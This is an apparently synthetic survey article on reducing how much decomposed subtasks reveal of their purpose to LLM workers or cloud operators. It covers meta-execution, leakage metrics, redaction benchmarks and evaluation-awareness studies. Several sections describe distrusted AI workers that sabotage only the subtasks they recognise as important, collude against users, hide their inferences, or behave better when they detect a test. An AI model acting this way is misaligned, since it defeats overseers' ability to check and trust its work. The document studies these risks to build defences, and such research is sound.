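# Making Decomposed Subtasks Reveal Less of Their Purpose

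## Why anyone would hide what a subtask is for

Task decomposition means splitting a large job into smaller ones, giving each to someone who can do it alone, and combining the results. Engineering firms have long worked this way, and AI developers now do too, using a program that splits a job among several language models and assembles their answers. The *decomposer* is the trusted person or program that splits the job and combines the results. A *worker* is the model or person that answers one subtask and sees only what the decomposer sends. The *purpose* is what the whole job is for.

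A worker who sees only one piece of a task may not know what the piece is for, and some researchers want to ensure this. In AI safety, they distrust the worker or whoever wrote the input; in privacy research, they distrust the company whose server the worker runs on. Splitting a task rarely hides its purpose by itself. A worker asked only to check whether twelve hospitals' ventilator orders fit the available stock can guess much of the rest. *Purpose leakage* is how much an observer's guess about the purpose improves after seeing one or more subtasks. The *observer* is whoever tries to infer the purpose, either the worker itself or the operator of its server. Techniques for reducing leakage include deleting details, rewording, disguising the problem as a different one, hiding it among fakes, and splitting it at random. Most of the measurements come from privacy research, while the safety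 case still rests mainly on argument.

### Working without the big picture

The nonprofit Ought ran a research project on whether people can solve a hard problem together when none of them sees the whole. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that its answer reaches you at once. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, 10,100 assistants can work on one question without any of them thinking for more than 15 minutes.

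In Ought's 2018 design, each worker had a workspace with a question and a scratchpad, and could ask subquestions that went to other workers. Workers passed long material as pointers. For example, a worker asked why the hero of a novel crashed the car would get a reference to the book, and could pass that reference on without reading the book. Pointers and short time limits push the work toward small mechanical steps, such as applying an operation to every item on a list, and the worker doesn't need to know what the operation or the items are about.

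In Ought's design, the workers' ignorance of the purpose was a by-product. Ought wanted deliberation recorded in small, explicit steps so that machine learning could imitate them. Isolating the workers kept thinking from building up in anyone's head, where it would go unrecorded. An obvious hard case for this design was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a student solves with concepts built up over weeks.

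Recent work splits tasks much more finely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a job for large language models (LLMs) into microsteps, each of which must be simple enough for a model to get right with reasonable probability. It leaves open which kinds of task can't be split this way. It suggests that there could be major safety benefits if important real-world problems can be, which is far from certain.

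### Guarding the worker against bad inputs

One safety argument concerns workers who mean well. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that any reasoner probably has some inputs that make it go badly wrong, such as a trick, a threat, or a persuasive but unsound argument. An AI trained to imitate people would inherit those weak spots. Christiano proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find such an input. He used the term *security amplification* for the problem of combining many copies of a reasoner into a system that is much harder to attack than any single copy.

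His candidate method was *meta-execution*, in which no worker sees the whole input or follows the whole line of reasoning. Each worker sees a short message containing pointers, and can open a pointer, ask another worker a question, or reply. Suppose a worker fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no worker reads that phrase. One worker handles "the sentence with list of words [x]", others each know a single word and answer questions about it, and another ends up with something like "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". The workers also behave partly at random, so an attacker cannot rely on steering them into producing the phrase themselves. When a judgment rests on intuition that nobody can break down further, the system can ask the question many times with random changes to the details, so that a flaw tied to one version does not decide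 the outcome.

Christiano later tried to say when splitting really makes a question safer, and purpose leakage turns up in the middle of the argument. Imagine a random process for producing questions. Half the time it thinks up some larger question and then picks one of the $N$ subquestions that come up in answering it. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that the process produces $Q$, and call $-\log \mu(Q)$ the complexity of $Q$, so that rare questions count as complex. The subquestion "when did [a] happen?" can come from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", and it collects probability from every such parent $Q_i$:

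$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The subquestion $Q'$ is therefore simpler than its parent as long as the parent holds at most $1/(2N)$ of the combined probability of all the possible parents, where $N$ is the number of subquestions per question. The argument fails if someone could guess the parent from the subquestion with more confidence than this. If each question has 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

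Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ different queries contain no attack on a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Those numbers correspond to pieces about 10 and 38 words long in ordinary English.

None of this is established, and Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one. Hiding individual words does little against a persuasive bad argument, because somebody has to judge the argument at some point. The hope is only that workers can judge it in abstract steps. Christiano later added a note to the original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. The remaining, more modest idea is that an attacker has a harder time reaching a worker when a decomposer between them shortens, abstracts and varies what it passes on.

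### Guarding against the worker

Christiano's workers are cooperative, whereas *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) starts from AI systems that nobody understands well enough to trust and that people will use anyway. It proposes limiting what the systems know. Developers would first compress an AI to the shortest program that can still learn (MDL stands for minimum description length). Compression removes facts about the world because they take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again later. The learner could not deduce these facts by logic alone, such as whether the people outside speak English or Chinese. Developers would then teach each copy one narrow specialty, record everything they taught it, and reset it to a saved state after each task so that it accumulated nothing. Linked together, the specialists could do broad work, but each would have little of the specific knowledge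 needed to plan how to act on the world.

The same argument applies to subtasks. If a worker has bad goals but cannot work out what its subtask is for, it has little to target. It can still do the subtask badly, but it cannot save its sabotage for the subtasks where sabotage would matter.

Drexler conceded that some tasks carry significant information about the outside world, and that resetting the worker stops this information from accumulating but doesn't remove it from the current task. He also conceded that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, since somebody could assemble harmless specialists into a dangerous whole. The first problem matters more now than it did in 2015, because today's language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written. Their knowledge of the world is barely restricted, but a decomposer still controls the wording of the subtask.

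In January 2025 Drexler restated the general position in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in answer to the worry that advanced AI systems would collude against their users. He argues that collusion gets harder when the systems are many and diverse, when they can communicate only through narrow channels, when each makes a single decision with no history, and when they lack shared knowledge of strategically important circumstances. Hiding the purpose of subtasks is one way to keep that knowledge from them.

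Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about controlling advanced AI, replied to an earlier version of Drexler's argument. He wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it takes some hubris to think you can make them betray one another. They don't need to share goals, as long as each can model the others well enough to expect cooperation, and they may find a strategy you did not foresee. Drexler answered that this shows at most that some sets of AI systems would collude, whereas he needs only some workable arrangement in which they do not.

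Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about narrowness than their quarrel suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, though he doubted that they could do enough good. He also thought that building one AI that thinks about a single engineering problem and never about minds was safer, if still hopeless, than building a set of AIs that watch each other for deceit. So both would keep a system's attention on a small technical matter. It is still unclear how much a worker can work out from the limited information in its subtasks. Drexler describes the worst case, a system that infers extensive knowledge of the world from minimal information. Careful editing of subtasks probably does little against such a worker, but it might do a lot against a less capable one, and people can measure how much.

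### Guarding against the server

The privacy reason is that a company or public body may not want a cloud provider to know what it is working on. It runs a small language model on its own machines and consults a stronger model in the cloud when a job is too hard for the small one. No AI is misbehaving in this case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Without Telling* that the usual precaution of deleting names and figures leaves the plan itself visible. A request to reschedule a production line may reveal a coming product launch, and a request to restructure a small firm's debts suggests that the firm is short of cash.

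Their observer is "honest but curious", a standard assumption in cryptography. The cloud answers every question properly, but its operator may keep the whole *transcript* and study it later. The transcript is everything the observer sees during the job, including follow-up questions.

A distrusted worker differs from a curious server operator because it may also change its answer. In the privacy setting, the harm is done once the operator learns the secret, such as a coming takeover bid, however good the advice was. In the safety setting, the harm comes through the worker's answer, so the worker has to guess the purpose while it is working, usually from one piece, whereas an operator can pool a month of pieces. That favours the decomposer, provided the worker keeps no memory between pieces and cannot communicate with other workers. Other differences make the decomposer's task harder. A worker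 may misbehave on only a vague sense that its piece belongs to something important, and it can do damage even if it guesses the purpose wrongly. The decomposer also has to check a distrusted worker's answers, whereas it can trust a curious server's apart from honest mistakes. A low rate of correct guesses in a privacy experiment is therefore encouraging but not conclusive evidence for the safety use.

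### The hospital example

Suppose a regional health authority faces a sudden rise in infectious disease. It has a limited stock of several kinds of medical supplies, and its hospitals differ in what they need and how urgently. The authority wants to divide the stock to minimize the harm from shortages, giving more weight to hospitals with more urgent needs. Its own small model cannot work this out reliably, so the authority replaces every hospital name, stock level and priority weight with a placeholder, then asks a stronger model.

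Anybody who reads the sanitized request still learns that a health authority is rationing supplies among hospitals, and may conclude that an epidemic is under way. Wang and colleagues, who devised the example, divide the purpose into two parts. The *context* is the real-world setting: hospitals, medical supplies, scarcity. The *operation* is the computation or decision that the client wants, here the allocation of limited stock so as to minimize priority-weighted shortage. (In their tests on a range of other tasks, a cloud model identified the purpose at the first guess 93–99% of the time when only the sensitive values were missing.)

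A client may want to hide either part. The authority might want to conceal the emergency but not mind the cloud knowing that someone has an allocation problem. Or the emergency may already be public, and the secret is how the authority ranks its hospitals. The two parts are hard to separate, because hospitals, demands and a limited stock suggest allocation even if no one mentions it. For a distrusted worker, the context is probably the more important part to hide, since a worker who has it knows who would be hurt if the numbers were wrong. This is a judgment about the safety use, which the privacy experiments did not test.

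Hiding either part makes it harder for a bad worker to do harm, but it also keeps a good one from objecting. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that splitting a task can hide the user's intent from an AI agent, which then fails to notice the danger.

More generally, the details that make a subtask solvable also tend to make it recognizable. The health authority can remove the word "hospital" without hindering a worker who is designing an allocation procedure. But it has to keep the limit on the stock, because without one the best plan is to give everyone everything they asked for. It also has to keep the priorities, or the worker will treat a full intensive-care ward like a clinic with a week's reserve. Anybody could recognize an allocation problem from the limited stock, competing demands and unequal priorities. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty: the task must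 be changed enough to hide its purpose but still keep the structure the cloud model needs to give useful advice. For some questions, no change can do both. A client who wants to know what a particular drug does, for example, has to name the drug, which reveals what the question is about.

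## Measuring how much a subtask gives away

A decomposer can check whether it has hidden a subtask's purpose well enough by showing the subtask to an observer and asking what it is for. It should do this both before and after disguising the subtask, because if the observer couldn't guess the purpose before, failing to guess it afterward doesn't show that the disguise helped.

### The guessing test

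Suppose the health authority in the hospital example hands out the ventilator check as a subtask. The decomposer lists candidate purposes, such as responding to an epidemic, auditing purchases, preparing a merger or closing a hospital. It asks the observer to guess the purpose before seeing the subtask, then shows the subtask and asks for a ranked list of guesses. It repeats this for many jobs whose purposes it knows and computes two scores. *Hit@1* is the share of jobs for which the first guess is right, and *Hit@5* is the share for which the right answer is among the top five. The purpose leakage is how much the score rises when the observer sees the subtask.

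A high Hit@5 may be enough for an operator with time to follow up five leads, but a worker that must decide immediately whether to sabotage its answer depends more on its first guess. First-guess and top-five accuracy can differ a lot. When Wang and colleagues tested a method that hides the real request among five fakes, the cloud model's first guess at the operation was right 26–30% of the time, but its top five guesses included it 63–66% of the time.

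Wang and colleagues also scored the context, the operation and both together separately. This matters because a disguise can hide one and leave the other visible. When they tried to hide only the context, the cloud model never identified it, but still identified the operation on the first try 31–59% of the time.

Their main results don't include a score for guessing without the transcript. That makes little difference when the score with the transcript is 95%, but a score of 30% is hard to interpret if some operations, such as dividing up a budget, are common enough to guess without it. Small samples are also a problem, because the true rate could still be about 3% after zero correct guesses in 100 independent jobs. That may be too high if one correct guess could do serious harm.

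### Counting leakage in bits

Computer scientists who study how programs leak secrets have worked on the same problem for longer. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes a growing consensus that leakage is the difference or ratio between an observer's uncertainty before and after seeing the output. Uncertainty can be measured in more than one way, and the choice of measure can change how well a disguise appears to work.

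Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed using the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of purpose $x$ before the observer sees anything, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the decomposer sends text $y$ when the purpose is $x$. The best possible observer succeeds with these probabilities before and after seeing the text:

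$$V_{\text{before}} = \max_x \pi(x), \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_y \max_x \pi(x)\,C(y \mid x)$$

*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}$$

With 20 equally likely purposes, a blind guess is right 5% of the time. If the observer is right 40% of the time after reading the subtask, its chances are eight times higher, so the subtask has leaked $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. A rise from 50% to 100% is only one bit, even though it leaves the observer certain, so it's worth reporting both success rates along with the bits. The formula assumes a perfect guesser. If the 40% comes from testing one particular model, 3 bits is a minimum, subject to sampling error.

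The older measure is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the purpose:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2 \pi(x)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the purpose $X$ before seeing the text $Y$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Smith objected that two programs can have about the same mutual information even though the secret is far easier to guess from one than from the other.

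The same can happen with subtasks. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely purposes, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. One disguise hides the purpose perfectly in nine subtasks out of ten and reveals it completely in the tenth. Another lets an observer rule out half the purposes from every subtask. Both leak exactly one bit of mutual information. But an observer who sees one subtask guesses the purpose correctly about 10% of the time under the first disguise and 0.2% of the time under the second. The min-entropy leakage is 6.7 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

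Even the 10% is an average, which hides the subtasks that give everything away. If a job has 30 subtasks and each has an independent 10% chance of revealing the purpose, there is a 96% chance that at least one does. Leakage can also build up across subtasks that individually reveal little, a problem that comes up again with randomized splitting. When one exposed subtask is enough to cause serious harm, the decomposer should look at the most revealing subtask rather than the average.

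A single correct guess is also sometimes the wrong standard. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) uses a generalization called *g-leakage*, in which the tester chooses a function $g$ that sets how much each guess is worth to the observer for each possible truth. The score is then the highest expected gain the observer can achieve. Hit@5 fits this scheme if a "guess" is a set of five purposes, worth 1 when the set contains the truth. For the safety use, a tester could give full marks to a worker that works out only that lives are at stake, because knowing that may be enough for it to misbehave.

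### What models infer from a short text

Current models are very good observers, at least when the secret is who wrote something. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text and asked for its author, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authorship, so the model could not have memorized the answers. If each of the 3,342 reviewers was equally likely, a blind guess would be right 0.03% of the time, and a single review leaked nearly 11 bits.

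A short passage can be enough to identify its writer. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument) that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. Longer texts make identification easier. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words.

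One of their experiments comes close to measuring how much a model can infer from a bare description, which a decomposer needs to know. They took 34 recent papers on language processing and gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of each. Given five keywords on a paper's topic and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. Reducing a paper to its topic hid most of what the model could use, but the title and abstract were enough to identify an author for about half the papers.

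Average accuracy understates the risk, because the models' confidence predicts fairly well when they are right. Fable 5.2 named the correct author for 27% of public texts, but it was right 87% of the time on the quarter of texts where it put its confidence at 25% or higher. A distrusted worker could use its confidence to misbehave only on the few subtasks it recognizes and behave well on the rest. So a decomposer should also ask the observer how confident it is, and score the confident guesses separately.

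The figures for recognizing authors don't transfer directly to recognizing purposes. Recognizing an author depends on having read that person before. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated most familiar. Every large model has read about hospitals, budgets and product launches, so common purposes are probably easier to recognize than most people's prose, though an unusual private project may be harder to recognize.

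Models can also infer personal facts about people they can't name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoProfiler, a system that extracted attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. It worked from a person's accumulated posts, so it is closer to an operator reading a whole transcript than to a worker reading one subtask.

Desai and colleagues also had a model rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On a smaller set of private reviews, author identification fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. The result on papers is the better guide to how well rewriting would hide a subtask's purpose, because purpose lies mostly in what the subtask asks for rather than how it is phrased.

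### Recognizing a test

*Evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, is the best-studied case of a model inferring what a prompt is for. Researchers care about it because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during the test than afterwards.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent. They also ran the guessing test for purpose by asking what each evaluation was testing for, in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the models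 did far better than chance.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model did best. One of their questions is whether, if the model gave a subtly wrong answer, "anyone [would] likely be negatively affected in a concrete, real-world way". A worker that wanted to do damage would need to answer this question, so a decomposer could add it to its own test.

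To hide the purpose of a subtask, it helps to know which clues models rely on. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models explain why they took a prompt for a test or for real use. They then had a larger model sort the explanations into categories from Needham and colleagues:

| Model | Format and artificial inputs | Reasoning about intent, or recalling a benchmark |
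|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

The smallest models based their decisions on cues like multiple-choice letters or a city called "Exampleville", while the larger ones more often based theirs on why anyone would send such a prompt. Tracing the decisions back to individual words showed a similar difference. The top 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Rewriting the telltale wording changed the verdict to "real use" for 60% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48% with Phi-3 Medium.

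Six small models are weak evidence for a trend, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes test detection mainly to instruction tuning rather than size. But if the shift is real, removing telltale words will work best on the workers people worry about least. A subtask full of placeholders such as "hospital [H]" also has the artificial look that small models associate with tests. A worker that thinks it is being tested may behave unusually well, which would make it look more trustworthy than it is.

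### When a low score is misleading

Testing against a weak observer can make a disguise look more effective than it is. Lermen and colleagues tried to match pairs of pseudonymous profiles belonging to the same person. An older statistical method found almost none of the matches at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of its guesses had to be right. Their method, built on language models, found up to 68%. Anyone who had tested only the older method would have concluded that the profiles were safe. Results also depend on which language model is used and how much it reasons. On the conference reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5%. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only a little information about, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

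Testing with the strongest model available works in the privacy setting, at least until somebody releases a stronger one. An operator who has kept the transcript can then try again to infer the purpose. In the safety setting, the strongest model available may be the worker that the decomposer distrusts, and that worker has a reason to hide what it can infer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers, and that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. A decomposer can use a weaker model that it trusts more, but then it has to guess how much more the worker would infer.

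The observer should also know how the disguise works. Suppose the decomposer always retells a job as a story from another field. An observer who knows this will look for other jobs with the same structure, instead of believing the story and guessing wrong. Methods tend to become public, and a model may have read about this one in training. In a fair test, the observer is therefore given an explanation of the method and some earlier subtasks with their real purposes.

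The choice of candidates can make the measured leakage too high or too low. If only one of 20 candidates involves medicine, the word "dose" is enough to identify it, and the test overstates what the observer could have worked out without the list. A list of similar purposes, such as several different reasons for counting ventilators, makes the test harder and gives a better measure of what the subtask reveals. But a short list can also understate leakage, because 20 equally likely candidates allow a maximum of 4.3 bits, even if the observer could have picked the purpose out of thousands.

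Lermen and colleagues found that as the list of candidates grew, the share of profiles they could match fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. Extrapolating from 10,000 candidates to a million, they estimated that they would still find about 35% of matches at 90% precision. They also varied how many profiles had a match. Even when only one in 10,000 did, their method found at least 9% of the matches at the same precision. This matters for the safety use, where a worker may handle thousands of routine subtasks for every one worth sabotaging. The rarity of important subtasks gives some protection, but a capable worker can wait for one it is sure is important.

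Testing one message at a time misses what the messages reveal together. For example, a harmless first request may be followed by a question about why the plan failed for patients on ventilators. Wang and colleagues therefore had the cloud model guess from the complete transcript, which is the right test for an operator. A test for a worker should include everything that worker will see or remember.

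The wording of the question can greatly change the result. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about two sets of test transcripts, one of coding problems and one of office work. It classed at most 5% as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from. They also found that a fixed set of questions, chosen by Needham and colleagues because it worked well on one model, could understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Asking in several ways and keeping the best-performing questions makes an underestimate less likely.

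Finally, a model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its written output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of six open models. In every model, a linear classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. This is partly because nobody asked the models whether they were being tested, and a model may do better when asked directly, as it is in a guessing test. An AUROC of 0.7 is also modest, and at some layers the classifier did worse than chance. Still, a decomposer that can read a worker's activations could train a classifier to predict the purpose from them, then check whether the classifier still works on disguised subtasks.

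The observer's explanations are a poor guide to what needs hiding. Piper found that the models' reasons for naming her were often nonsense, even when the name was right. Desai and colleagues found something similar when they asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before language models existed as proof that a text was human. But when Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, the model's verdicts changed no more than when they reran the same prompt. To find which detail gives a subtask away, the decomposer has to remove a suspected detail and run the test again.

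## Removing details the worker does not need

The simplest way to make a subtask reveal less is to leave out details the worker does not need. In privacy research, *redaction* means deleting a detail or replacing it with a placeholder, and *generalization* means replacing it with something vaguer, such as "a city" instead of "New York".

### Editing one subtask

The decomposer checks whether removing each phrase from the subtask would make the answer worse. It deletes the phrases that make no difference and generalizes those the worker needs only in outline. If the worker needs names only to tell things apart, the decomposer replaces each name with its own placeholder throughout. It keeps a private list matching placeholders to names and uses it to restore the names in the answer.

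Suppose the health authority in the hospital example starts with this subtask:

> After last week's surge in flu admissions, the regional health authority has 60 ventilators left. St Mary's in Northport needs 40, and its intensive-care ward is full, so it has priority 3. Lakeside Clinic needs 30 but has a week's reserve, so it has priority 1. How should Dr Osei divide the ventilators to minimize the total shortage, weighted by priority?

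The edited version could be:

> There are 60 units. Site A needs 40 and has priority 3. Site B needs 30 and has priority 1. Divide the units to minimize the total shortage, weighted by priority.

The worker answers that A should get 40 units and B 20, and the decomposer replaces A and B with St Mary's and Lakeside. The decomposer can leave out the full ward and the week's reserve because the priority numbers already reflect them. If the worker had to set the priorities itself, it would need both facts, which strongly suggest a hospital.

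In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this for requests to cloud models. It keeps the list of placeholders in memory and discards it after restoring the answer. If the program crashes, nobody can restore the answer, but the researchers prefer that to storing the list in a file that could leak everything at once. Their placeholders show the type of the missing item, as in EMAIL_1, which helps a worker write a sensible answer. A label like HOSPITAL_1 would give away the context, though, so the example uses "site". A decomposer should also pick new placeholders for each subtask. Otherwise, a worker that remembers earlier ones could tell from the repeated placeholders that the subtasks belong to the same job.

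Placeholders make a text look artificial. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) instead uses realistic fakes, such as "Ashley Wise" for "Sarah Mitchell". On 1,123 synthetic queries, the versions with fakes scored 94.85% for similarity to the original text, compared with 81.59% for versions with bracketed placeholders. These scores are for the questions, and the answers may not improve by as much. Fakes are harder to change back to the real details. A worker may shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", but a program that replaced every "Ashley" would also change "Ashley County". SurrogateShield searches for the full fake name first, and for its parts only if the full name doesn't appear. For the safety use, a realistic fake is less likely than a placeholder to make the worker think it is being tested. But a fake city has its own climate and laws, which could change the answer.

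### Deciding what the worker needs

Most redaction software decides what to remove by the type of information. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source program, looks for things like names and phone numbers and replaces what it finds. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that this approach removes some details the task needs and keeps others it doesn't. For example, a model needs to know about a user's peanut allergy when suggesting hiking snacks, but not when writing a script to rename files. A rule about allergies has to treat both requests the same way.

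They instead call a detail *essential* if the remote model needs it for this particular task, and *non-essential* if it is sensitive but the model could do without it. Their benchmark has 3,167 requests with both kinds labeled. For most of the 2,217 general requests, they chose the details first and had a model write a request that included them, so they knew the right labels in advance. Another 345 came from real conversations. The 950 medical requests are exam questions with irrelevant personal details added. In the medical requests, the details that look most private, such as symptoms and test results, are often the evidence for the diagnosis.

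Their system follows an arrangement from Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*. A small trusted model rewrites the request, a stronger remote model answers the rewritten version, and a trusted model combines that answer with the original request. Huang and colleagues trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning, with this score for each rewrite:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if any non-essential detail survives} \\ \rho^{\alpha} L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

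Here $\rho$ is the share of essential details that the rewrite keeps, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives extra credit for the first few details kept. If $\alpha$ were ½, keeping one of four details would earn 0.5 rather than 0.25. $L$ is at most 1 and shrinks when the rewrite is longer than a model answer, which discourages padding.

If even one unneeded detail remains, it cancels all the credit for usefulness. This rule suits the goal of hiding a purpose, since a single phrase can give it away. Both parts of the score mattered. Removing the penalty for leaks raised the share of general requests with at least one leak from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the credit for essential details, the rewriter kept only 29.9% of them on the medical set, down from 71.0%.

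The next table compares four methods. Qwen2.5 7B is the trusted model that writes the final answer in all of them except Presidio. PUFT uses a local model with no special training to sort the details into essential and non-essential. "Leak" is the share of requests in which at least one non-essential detail survived. "Quality" is the share of answers that were at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the unedited request or, on the medical set, the share that were correct.

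| Method | General: leak | Essentials kept | Quality | Medical: leak | Essentials kept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 89.6% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 63.4% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 80.6% | 59.0% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 50.1% | 96.0% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 59.8% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

The general requests support the argument against removal by type, because Presidio left something unnecessary in nine out of ten of them. The medical results fit the argument less well, because Presidio leaked less than the trained rewriter, kept more of the evidence and got slightly more answers right. With a different local model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriter got more answers right, at 66.7%. Over-removal on the medical set came mostly from the methods that rewrite freely, especially PUFT, which lost nearly three quarters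 of the evidence.

Protection substantially reduced accuracy on the medical questions. The 7B model got 47.3% right alone, and GPT-4o got 79.5% right when it saw the unedited questions. Accuracy with the trained rewriter was 62.0%, which preserved a little under half of the benefit of asking GPT-4o.

The leak rates also understate leakage, since they count only listed details that survive word for word or in close paraphrase. When GPT-4o-mini checked the trained rewriter's output for a broader range of privacy problems, it found at least one in 68.4% of cases. The most common problem was that harmless-looking details together narrowed down who the person was. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is weak against this kind of inference, which a worker would rely on to guess a subtask's purpose.

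Privacy labels mark facts about people. For the safety use, someone would have to mark the details a decomposer needs to find, which are those that show who will use the answer and what happens if it is wrong. For example, "last week's surge in flu admissions" reveals more about the purpose than Dr Osei's name does, even though it identifies nobody.

Models are bad at predicting which details they need, so *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) determines this by testing. Its program first tries the most heavily redacted version of a request and checks whether the answer is still good enough. If it isn't, the program restores details one step at a time, trying the more private versions first. On real chat requests, GPT-5 still answered well enough with 85.7% of the personal details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer.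 For Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be removed. Models asked to predict the result without any trials tended to keep a vaguer version of details that could have been deleted.

A decomposer can't use this method unchanged on a worker it distrusts. For open-ended requests, the check compares the new answer with the answer to the original request, so the model being tested has already seen the full request. The decomposer would instead have to run the trials on invented jobs of the same kind, or on another model, whose needs may differ. The most capable workers also need the fewest details but can infer the most from those that remain.

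### How much identifying text survives

Agyemang and colleagues compared eight ways of protecting a request. Four are practical today: answering it locally, redacting it, rephrasing it and randomly changing some words. The others rely on special hardware, on sending a model's internal values instead of text, or on cryptography, including encrypted inference, which they estimate is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Their benchmark has 1,300 prompts with 4,014 marked items. Some prompts contain ordinary personal data, and others passwords and keys or a company's own code. The hardest set identifies people only by implication, as in "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor".

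The table gives the share of marked items that survived in whole or in part:

| Technique | Personal data | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction with name recognition | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| The same, plus rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Answering locally where possible | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| All three together | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

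Redaction works well on details with a recognizable form. Pattern matching alone left 81.2% of the personal data in place, and adding software that recognizes names reduced this to 15.3%. Adding one rule for the format of employee numbers cut their leak rate from 79.8% to zero. A health authority that gave its decomposer a list of its hospitals would probably see a similar gain.

The combined result overstates how well the editing works, because the program answered many prompts locally, where nothing could leak. It answered 94.4% of the personal-data prompts and 54.0% of the implied-identity prompts this way. The leak rate over all the implied-identity prompts was 43.6%, so the implied identity survived editing in roughly 95% of those it sent. Answering locally amounts to the decomposer doing the subtask itself, which doesn't help when it needs the worker.

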